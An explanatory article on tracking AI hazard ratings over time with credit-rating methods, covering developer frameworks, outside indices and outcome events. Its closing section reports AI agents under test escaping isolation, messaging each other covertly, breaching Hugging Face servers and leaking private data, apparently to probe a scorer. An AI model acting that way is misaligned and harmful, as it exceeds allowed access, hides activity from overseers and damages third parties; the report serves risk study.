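# Tracking AI hazard ratings over time with methods from credit rating research

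## How credit ratings work and how their changes are recorded

A credit rating is a grade, usually a letter, for the risk that a borrower will fail to pay its debts. John Moody devised the first bond ratings more than a century ago, and companies called rating agencies now grade thousands of corporations, banks and governments. More recently, AI developers, government institutes and campaign groups have begun to publish similar hazard ratings, which are graded, dated judgments of how dangerous an AI model, a developer or a type of capability is.

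Credit ratings and AI hazard ratings are both issued on a particular day, but people rely on them for months or years, while the borrower loses customers or the AI model gains new tools. S&P Global Ratings (2025), one of the largest agencies, describes its ratings as opinions "as of the date they are expressed" and accepts no obligation to update them. Moody's, its main rival, calls a public rating a "monitored opinion". In practice, both agencies keep watching the borrowers they rate and change a rating when their view changes. They have kept dated records of these changes for decades, so researchers can measure how often and how early ratings change.

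### Who issues ratings and who pays

Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate the credit rating business. *The Performance of Corporate Credit Ratings* (Metz, 2012) reports that almost all corporate debt traded in North America carries a rating from two of them. Metz ran Moody's research on rating performance at the time. An agency can rate the borrower as a whole (an issuer rating) or a particular debt (an issue rating). The two may differ, because lenders who are repaid first in a bankruptcy take less risk than those repaid last.

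The borrower usually pays for its own rating, which creates a conflict of interest that studies of late downgrades examine. US regulation (*Disclosure requirements* in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations) requires an agency to state with each rating action whether the borrower or its underwriter paid, someone else paid, or nobody did.

### The letter scales

S&P's scale starts at AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to pay, and descends through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, for default. A plus or minus sign can follow any grade from AA to CCC. Moody's, in *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023), uses Aaa, Aa, A, Baa, Ba, B, Caa, Ca and C, and adds a 1, 2 or 3 to those from Aa to Caa, with 1 the best, which makes 21 grades in all.

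A notch is one step on a rating scale, including steps marked only by a change in sign or number. In November 2026, S&P Global Ratings reported in *All Credit Research* (2026) that it had raised Uzbekistan from BB to BB+ and Zambia from CCC+ to B-. Each country moved up one notch, although only Zambia's letter rating changed.

The most important line on the scale separates investment grade, which ends at BBB- (Baa3 at Moody's), from speculative grade, which starts at BB+ (Ba1). Many investors write this line into their rules, so a fund manager may have to sell a bond that drops below it (Cantor and Mann, 2006, *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*). A one-notch change across the line can therefore move much more money than a one-notch change between A+ and A.

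Each year S&P counts how many companies in each rating category defaulted. The table shows the long-run averages from S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025), along with Moody's corresponding letter ratings and risk descriptions.

| S&P | Moody's | Credit risk, as Moody's describes it | Average share of S&P-rated companies defaulting within a year, 1981–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
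| AAA | Aaa | lowest | 0.00% |
| AA | Aa | very low | 0.02% |
| A | A | low | 0.05% |
| BBB | Baa | moderate | 0.14% |
| BB | Ba | substantial | 0.56% |
| B | B | high | 2.93% |
| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca, C | very high, or already in or near default | 26.12% |

Default rates rise with every step down the rating scale, and the increases get larger. The rate for A is two and a half times the rate for AA, while the rate for the bottom group is almost nine times the rate for B. A notch therefore marks a difference in rank, not a fixed difference in risk. S&P's next study, which covers 2025, shows the same pattern over a longer horizon. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) gives five-year default rates of 0.41% for A- and 2.31% for BBB-.

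### What counts as default

An outcome event is the event that a rater tries to predict. In credit it is default, and the word covers more than bankruptcy. Moody's counts four events:

- a missed or delayed payment of interest or principal, unless the borrower pays within the grace period in the contract;
- a bankruptcy or receivership likely to cause missed payments;
- a distressed exchange, in which a struggling borrower persuades its lenders to swap their debt for something worth less and so escapes a likely default;
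- a change of terms that a government imposes to the lenders' cost, such as a forced switch of currency.

This definition of default excludes breaches of side conditions, such as a limit on total borrowing, as long as the borrower repairs the breach or makes any early repayment that the breach triggers. It also excludes clerical errors that the borrower corrects within a day or two. S&P's definition is similar. S&P assigns D to a borrower that it expects to stop paying nearly all its debts, and SD (selective default) to one that has failed to pay some debts but that it expects to keep paying the others.

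The number of defaults depends heavily on whether an agency counts distressed exchanges. S&P recorded 145 corporate defaults in 2024, of which 59.3% were distressed exchanges. An agency that counted only missed payments and bankruptcies would have found 59 defaults among the same companies, and its default rates would have been lower.

The two scales also treat default differently. S&P has a letter for default, while Moody's has none and instead grades a defaulted bond by how much of their money the lenders can expect to recover. These grades range from Caa1, or even slightly higher, if lenders should recover nearly all of it, down to C if they should recover less than 35%. A researcher can therefore find the date of a default in a bond's S&P rating history, but has to look it up separately when using Moody's ratings.

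### Expected loss and relative rank

Moody's grades recovery because its ratings cover the lender's expected loss as well as the likelihood of default. The Australian company AxsessToday, which no agency had rated, illustrates the difference. It defaulted in late 2018, and according to Sheridan, holders of its secured bonds got all of their capital back, while holders of its unsecured bonds got about 34%. Suppose that both bonds had carried a 2% chance of default beforehand. A rating of default risk alone would have been the same for both. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the share lost in default, so it would have been zero for the secured bond and 0.02 × 0.66, or about 1.3%, for the unsecured one.

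S&P's issuer ratings exclude recovery after default, but its issue ratings may include it. Users tend to ignore the difference. The California Department of Finance's *Rating Definitions* (2026) gives one definition for both AAA and Aaa, and another for both AA and Aa.

Neither Moody's nor S&P ties a letter rating to a fixed probability. Cantor and Mann write that Moody's ratings "do not necessarily imply fixed expected probabilities of loss", and Metz describes the aim as getting the order right, so that Aa is less risky than A. S&P also presents its ratings as a rank order. Of the companies that S&P rated in the B category, 0.25% defaulted in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. Someone who took B to mean the long-run average of about 3% a year would have overestimated the 2007 rate roughly twelvefold and underestimated the 2009 rate nearly fourfold. But B-rated companies defaulted more often than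 BB-rated ones in both years, as the ranking implied. The investment-grade line is a partial exception to this relative approach, since Moody's aims to keep defaults above it rare in absolute terms.

### Rating actions

An upgrade moves a rating towards less risk and a downgrade towards more. Most rating actions are neither. KBRA, a smaller agency, counted about 155,770 of its own rating actions from 2011 to 2025, and 88.5% of them were affirmations, which state that an existing rating still fits. Moody's uses a separate term, confirmation, when it has publicly put a rating under review and then decides not to change it. Both actions show users that the agency has reviewed the rating, which an unchanged rating alone does not.

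A withdrawal ends the rating, usually for a harmless reason. KBRA reports that 91.6% of the ratings it withdrew over those years ended because the borrower had repaid the debt in full. But some borrowers lose their ratings before or as they default. Historically, 14.8% of the defaults in S&P's database came from companies that no longer had a rating at the time, and S&P Global Ratings describes one lender, Credivalores of Colombia, whose rating ended just as it defaulted. Censoring is the general term for observation ending before the outcome is seen. US rules therefore require agencies to sort withdrawals by reason, into default, full repayment and everything else. The last category may include borrowers in trouble.

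### One company's rating history

Aldermoor Ferries, an invented company, borrows to buy ships in March 2018, and an agency that uses S&P's letters gives it a first rating of B+ with a stable outlook. The outlook is a notice of the rating's likely direction over the next year or two. By June 2023 fuel costs are reducing Aldermoor's profits, so the agency changes the outlook to negative but keeps the rating at B+. In February 2024 Aldermoor loses its busiest route, and the agency makes a watch placement, a stronger notice that the rating is under review, usually with a likely direction and a short time limit. Ten weeks later the agency ends the review and downgrades Aldermoor by two notches. It downgrades the company again in January 2025. Five days after that Aldermoor misses an interest payment, and when the 30-day grace period runs out the agency lowers the rating to D.

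| Date | Action | Rating afterwards | Does the US rule on rating histories cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2018 | First rating, stable outlook | B+ | Yes (the rating only) |
| 5 June 2023 | Outlook changed to negative | B+ | No |
| 20 February 2024 | Watch placement, negative | B+ | No |
| 2 May 2024 | Downgrade, end of review | B- | Yes |
| 10 January 2025 | Downgrade | CCC | Yes |
| 14 February 2025 | Default | D | Yes, as a downgrade |

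Aldermoor's decline is typical. S&P Global Ratings found that companies that defaulted between 1981 and 2024 had a median rating of B+ seven years before default, B- nine months before and CCC about a month before.

The last column of the table refers to the same US regulation that covers payment. For every first rating, upgrade, downgrade and withdrawal, an agency must publish its own name, the date, the identity of the borrower, the type of action and the resulting grade, in a free file that a computer can read. This is a sensible minimum, but Aldermoor's case shows what it misses. The outlook and the watch placement were the agency's first two warnings, and neither has to appear. Affirmations are missing too, so the five quiet years after 2018 look the same whether the agency checked the company every spring or forgot about it. The file can also lag. Where the borrower paid for the rating,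 the agency has twelve months to add an action, so the downgrade of May 2024 might not show up until May 2025, three months after the default that it foreshadowed. (Investors would have heard of it at the time. The delay affects people who study the free file.)

Yearly snapshots lose even more detail. S&P's annual table of rating changes compares each company's rating on the first and last day of the year and leaves out any changes in between. Aldermoor began 2025 at B-, so the table would count it as a B- company that defaulted, although it was rated CCC for the five weeks before it defaulted. Both descriptions are correct, but they give different impressions of how much warning the agency gave, and readers can choose between them only if the record includes exact dates.

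A usable record also needs a rule for when to count a rated entity as a new one. S&P treats a company that emerges from default as a separate entity with a new first rating. Its list of defaults for 2024 therefore includes the cinema chain AMC Entertainment three times, for defaults in January, May and July, each with a different date of first rating.

An agency sometimes revises its criteria and has to review a whole sector as a result. A rating can change in such a review even if nothing about the borrower has changed. A rating history should therefore record the date of each change and the version of the methodology used, which US agencies must disclose when they take a rating action. Without the version, nobody can later tell whether a rating changed because of the borrower or because of new criteria.

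### Which direction is worse

A credit rating goes down when risk goes up, whereas most AI hazard scales assign higher levels to greater danger. Moving a model from level 2 to level 3 on such a scale is therefore equivalent to a credit downgrade. A worsening change is any rating change towards more risk, such as a downgrade in credit or a raised level in AI. An easing change is any rating change towards less risk, such as an upgrade in credit or a lowered level in AI.

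Researchers who combine credit ratings and AI hazard ratings in one dataset can avoid mistakes by numbering the grades so that a higher number always means more risk. If AAA is 1 and D is 22, B+ is 14 and B- is 16, so Aldermoor's first downgrade is a change of +2. The model that moved from level 2 to level 3 has a change of +1. Both changes are now positive because both ratings worsened, but their sizes are still hard to compare, since one step on a scale with four or five levels may represent as large a change in risk as several steps on a scale with 22.

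## AI risk assessments that are revised over time

Published AI grades are of two kinds, which are easy to confuse. Hazard ratings measure how much harm a model could do or help someone do, while practice grades measure how carefully a company behaves, for example whether it tests its models before release and protects staff who report problems.

A company can score well on practice and still build very hazardous models. In July 2026, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave Anthropic the best practice grade of nine AI companies. The institute also described that half-year as a turning point in what AI can do. Its main example was Anthropic's own model Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them without human guidance.

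Only hazard ratings resemble credit ratings, because they concern harm that may or may not happen later. Practice grades are still relevant because some have several editions and readers can easily mistake an F for a measure of danger.

| Scheme | What it grades | Scale | Rater | When the rater reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Hazard of a model, in three categories | Below High, High, Critical | OpenAI | Before a release that might cross a level |
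| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Protections that a model needs because of its hazard | Numbered safety levels; since February 2026 mainly written reports | Anthropic, with some outside review | Every few months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Hazard of a model, by domain | Critical capability level reached or not | Google DeepMind | As new leading models appear |
| Concordia AI, Risk Index | Hazard of models from 15 developers, in four domains | Numerical index | Concordia AI | Reports by quarter |
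| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Practice of nine companies | A+ to F | Panel of seven experts | Twice a year |
| SaferAI, framework study | Written safety commitments of 12 companies | 0 to 100% | SaferAI | Occasionally |

All of these raters publish reasons for their ratings, at varying length. None of the scales comes with probabilities, so nobody can look up the chance that a model rated High will contribute to a disaster within a year. A reader of S&P's letter ratings can at least consult past default rates.

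### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI rated its 2026 models under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

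In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

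The rating process starts with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a given level. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper testing or conclude that the model has reached the level. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects them.

OpenAI conducts a review when it has a new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or an old model that it wants to offer in a new way, such as letting customers retrain it. It accepts that any single test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models. It promises to reassess "as needed" but does not commit to anything like a credit agency's regular affirmations of its ratings.

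OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, illustrates how much judgment goes into assigning a risk level. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory skill for the High biological threshold. One consisted of 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Astra scored 55.78%, above the benchmark of 31%, which is about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In another test, which involved repairing faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.36%, below the benchmark of 54%.

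Astra scored above the mark on three of the four tests, though OpenAI suspects that two of them have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution and said that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

The cybersecurity evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. Astra stayed below High in self-improvement.

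OpenAI has a larger conflict of interest than a credit rating agency because it rates its own models, whereas an agency is a separate company from the borrower that pays it. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and while it develops a model rated Critical. Because of Astra's rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. The delay is some evidence that the rating was honest, but outsiders cannot see the cases where OpenAI considered a higher level and decided against it.

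*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for its risk assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's original policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of capability with the protections Anthropic would need.

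Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally described models, but from October 2024 they described sets of protections, and a separate list of capabilities determined when a model needed the next set. An ASL is therefore only an indirect hazard rating. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require that level, though it had not established that it was.

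Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect less than five months later. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the ASLs in an appendix and devotes its main text to Risk Reports, which are written assessments of the risks from the company's models. Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes.

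A Risk Report can contain far more reasoning than a level, and a regular schedule requires Anthropic to reassess models already in use. But researchers cannot easily compare one long report with the next, and now have to read both to judge whether Anthropic's view of a hazard has worsened.

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. Each domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, has its own levels, and the company sets an alert threshold below a level to detect when a model is getting close. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company has since extended the framework to manipulation, to misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) and to models that only its own staff use.

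### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Each developer tests its own models in its own way, so OpenAI's High rating cannot be soundly compared with Anthropic's ASL-3. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, instead applies one set of benchmarks to models from 15 developers. It uses the results to calculate a Risk Index for each model in four domains. The index rises with a model's capability and falls with its safety, measured partly by how often it refuses harmful requests.

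Concordia's first report covers the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. The index is built from test scores, so the 50% rise does not mean that a loss of control had become 50% more likely.

The figures also track the highest index reached so far, which cannot fall when later models score lower. Suppose that four models, in order of release, have indices of 40, 50, 45 and 48. The record goes from 40 to 50 and stays there, although both later models are less hazardous than the second. Similarly, the indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined in three of the four domains, while those of xAI's Grok models rose sharply in loss of control.

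OpenAI's GPT models stayed low in every domain in Concordia's assessment, but in July 2025 OpenAI itself treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High in the biological category. Both assessments can be right because OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract, while Concordia gives a model credit for refusing. A dataset that combines the two should record whether each rating describes hazard before or after safeguards.

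Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 out of 100 within a year, so it cannot rise that much again, however dangerous the next models are. If the index flattens, Concordia's readers will need to check whether the models have stopped getting more hazardous or the tests have become too easy.

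### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's index has been issued regularly for longer than any other outside assessment. The institute's staff collect evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, and each member of an expert panel grades every company in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute averages the grades and publishes its evidence but keeps each panelist's grades confidential.

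| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Some of these moves are smaller than they look. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the latest edition, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within about a year. Its practices may have improved and then deteriorated, or the panel may have changed its mind, since members choose their own weights for the evidence. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because individual grades are confidential.

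The index also captures changes in companies' safety commitments, which hazard ratings would miss. The 2026 panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Weakening or dropping such a promise doesn't change a model's capabilities, but it may well make an accident more likely.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, examines the written promises in more detail. Its July 2025 ratings ranged from 35% for Anthropic to 18% for xAI. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and an explanation for each company on each criterion.

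Anthropic again scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks. The gap between the best existing practices and the median company was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. This is the most important finding for tracking hazard ratings. Most thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which a company can later interpret more loosely without changing the text.

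Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded only what companies had written down, and that a company may do more or less than it promises. California's law on frontier AI may make these documents an even less reliable guide to what companies do. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

### A dated record of changes

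A credit rating history follows the same borrower for years, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model gets its own first rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and its successor, Astra, Critical. It never raised Sol's rating to Critical, so strictly speaking these are two first ratings rather than a rating change.

A usable series therefore has to track each developer in each domain and record the highest level that any of the developer's models has reached. By this rule, Astra's rating counts as a worsening for OpenAI in cybersecurity. The table applies the rule and marks changes of method separately.

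| Date | Rater | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework, with levels Low, Medium, High and Critical | New scale |
| February 2025 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity: Low to Medium, with the research agent deep research | Worsening change |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Low and Medium abolished; persuasion no longer rated | Change of method |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-2 to ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution | Worsening change |
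| July 2025 | OpenAI | Biological and chemical: High, with ChatGPT agent, as a precaution | Worsening change |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Concordia AI | Record Risk Index up 17% to 50% in a year, depending on domain | Worsening change |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Company plans as though new models could be High in cybersecurity | Warning |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity: High, with GPT-5.3-Codex | Worsening change |
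| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Third version of the policy, built around Risk Reports | Change of method |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Company "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity for Astra | Warning |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Cybersecurity: High to Critical, with Astra | Worsening change |

The December 2025 warning comes from *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025). The August warning comes from *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), which OpenAI published the day after reaching its conclusion. That announcement resembled a watch placement, and OpenAI resolved it 25 days later.

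OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rose from Medium to High in about a year and from High to Critical in about seven months. These two intervals are very little evidence of acceleration, and OpenAI changed its scale during the first.

The table contains no easing changes, partly because the counting rule uses each developer's highest level so far, which can only stay the same or rise. A series limited to models still in use could fall when a company retires a dangerous model, but it would need retirement dates as well as release dates.

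### When the method changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how a new method can hide changes in risk. The company said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new rules, concedes that any decent model would be at least Medium by then, but argues that the lower levels had helped people think about how models differed.

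For someone studying rating changes, the commentary's argument is more convincing, because under the new rules a model can go from nearly harmless to just short of High without any change in its published level. A credit agency that merged every grade above BB would have the same problem, even if no investor had ever used the finer grades.

Researchers can make the series consistent by applying the coarser scale to the whole period. If 0 means below High, 1 means High and 2 means Critical, OpenAI's cybersecurity series starts at 0 in 2023, rises to 1 in February 2026 and reaches 2 in September 2026. The series no longer shows the rise from Low to Medium in February 2025. The fix is also imperfect because OpenAI revised its definitions of High and Critical.

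The persuasion ratings can't be repaired this way. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium when the company stopped rating the category. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, so the end of the series does not indicate a change in risk. Researchers should treat the series as censored, like a withdrawn credit rating, and record the last value as Medium and everything after April 2025 as unknown, not as zero.

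The same revision split a category called model autonomy into three. OpenAI kept self-improvement as a rated category and moved the other two, a model's ability to act alone over long periods and its ability to survive and copy itself, to a list of research topics. A self-improvement rating from 2026 covers less than an autonomy rating from 2024, so joining the two into one series would be a mistake.

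Test scores can change while the assigned risk level stays the same. In the biological tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer so that a model cannot appear harmless merely by declining to respond. Astra refused more often than earlier models, so some of its scores jumped. OpenAI attributes most of that jump to safety training rather than greater biological skill. A reader who saw only the scores would have wrongly concluded that the model had become much more dangerous.

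OpenAI handled another change in the same system card better. It retired two of its three tests for the Critical biological threshold and introduced three new ones, but reported the old results one last time alongside the new. This lets readers compare both methods on the same model. Astra did not reach the Critical mark on any of the four current tests, so the change did not alter its level.

Changes in indicators also create breaks in the grades for companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute used 33 indicators in summer 2025, 35 in the winter edition and 37 in 2026. The two added in 2026 cover major safety incidents and military use of AI, both in the area called current harms. A company with large military contracts could lose marks there in 2026 for conduct that the previous edition had not graded separately. The institute could measure the effect by also publishing each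 company's 2026 score without the new indicators.

Stelling and colleagues found weaker commitments in later versions of several frameworks, with no change log or explanation. A weaker commitment affects hazard ratings when it raises a threshold, because a model can then stay below a level it would have reached under the old text. OpenAI and Anthropic do publish change logs, so researchers at least know the date from which to look for a break in the ratings.

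The next break in OpenAI's series of ratings may already be under way. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as release. In late September it was still working on how to codify safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). If OpenAI replaces its levels, it could preserve the series by rating Astra under both the old and new rules.

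## What an AI hazard rating can be checked against

Credit researchers check a consistent series of ratings against a dated list of defaults. AI hazard ratings have no agreed counterpart to that list.

The case for using credit methods anyway is an argument by analogy. Researchers can measure how good credit ratings are because five conditions roughly hold:

1. Raters assess the same thing repeatedly.
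2. The grades have an order.
3. People can recognise the outcome event when it happens.
4. There are enough cases to count.
5. The rating does not change the outcome.

The same methods should work on AI hazard ratings if these conditions also hold for them. Each condition is open to a serious objection, and even credit ratings do not fully meet the last one.

### Testing the analogy

Tracking each developer in each domain gets round the rapid turnover of AI models, but even a single model's capabilities vary with its tools, the software around it and how many copies work together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no standard way to list the parts on which such a system depends. Borrowers change too, and a credit rating is supposed to reflect those changes. Aldermoor Ferries, for example, was a different business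 after it lost its busiest route. The condition holds well enough if the rater records the exact version, tools and safeguards to which each rating applies.

The order of the grades holds only within one category. Critical is worse than High in the same category, but nobody has shown whether High in biology is better or worse than Critical in cybersecurity. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or their own previous one. That baseline can move. If ten successive models each add 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk ends up at 2.6 times its original level, though each step looks small.

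Like AI hazard ratings, credit ratings are mainly rankings, and researchers can test a ranking without knowing how far apart the grades are. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. In one set of tests, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol succeeded on 14% and 17%. The higher-rated model did better on both, but one pair of models from one developer is weak evidence that the ratings rank models correctly.

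The outcome event is harder to recognise in AI than in credit, because AI incidents come in degrees, whereas a missed payment has an amount and a due date. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, places incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and one for what it did to hide this. Any cut-off on such scales is partly arbitrary, but so is credit agencies' decision to count distressed exchanges as defaults. The agencies handle this by writing down a definition in advance and applying it to everyone, and AI raters could do the same.

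The most damaging objection is that there are too few cases. Suppose that 12 models rated High are each in use for a year, and none contributes to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. If each model independently had a yearly chance *p* of contributing to such harm, the chance that none would is (1 − *p*)^12, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 22%. The result is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of one in five for each model. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% at the same 5% threshold would take about 3,000 years of use without such harm, added up over all the models.

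Credit research has a milder version of this problem, because borrowers with the highest ratings almost never default. Researchers partly address this by studying downgrades, which are much more common. Similarly, AI hazard ratings can be checked against events that are milder or earlier than a catastrophe, but this helps only if those events are informative about the catastrophe.

An AI hazard rating is supposed to change the outcome, which is why OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release. It is therefore best to check the rating against something it cannot affect, such as what the model can do with its safeguards switched off.

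### The break-in at Hugging Face

Any definition of an outcome event has to account for the July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI left off the protections it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but it tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

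OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. The agents misused a service for installing software, first to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online. The next day agents exploited two previously unknown flaws to take information from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

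A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Sol, the public model rated High, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had impossible tasks. They had already worked out the hidden data by other means but believed the automatic scorer would check how they got it. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

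In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were trying to get the test solutions. METR gave a different motive five weeks later. A researcher who had coded the incident from the first statement would have had to correct the entry.

### Three candidate outcome events

| Outcome event | What it measures | How long it takes to resolve | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
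| Realised harm | Danger in actual use, including attackers, defenders and luck | Days to many years | Define harm narrowly, disclose little, blame the user |
| Capability confirmed by later testing | What the model can do under test conditions | Often months; about three for Astra | Train on the test, choose the testers, restrict access |
| Judgment by an independent panel | Whether the rating fits the evidence, in the panel's view | Weeks to months once the panel has access | Choose the members, the question or the documents |

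Realised harm matters most to the public, but it is a noisy check on a rating. A very dangerous model may cause no harm because nobody uses it in an attack, while a weaker one may cause a great deal because one hospital neglected its software. Data on harm are also poor. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that misuse of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

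Even the date of a harm can be uncertain. At OpenAI, an agent left its first unauthorised message on 12 May, 68 days before the alert. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how important the activity was. A developer that looks less carefully for harms, or publishes less about them, will appear to have a safer record.

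Later tests offer a quicker way to check a rating. Three months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of an attack exercise on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Astra and its successor broke into the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the successor broke in on all 12 of its runs.

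This supports Astra's rating but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's Critical level refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and Zero Energy is one simulated network. The choice of test also matters. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of Irregular's challenges at the highest difficulty, Elite, so a researcher who had checked the rating against those would have recorded it as unconfirmed.

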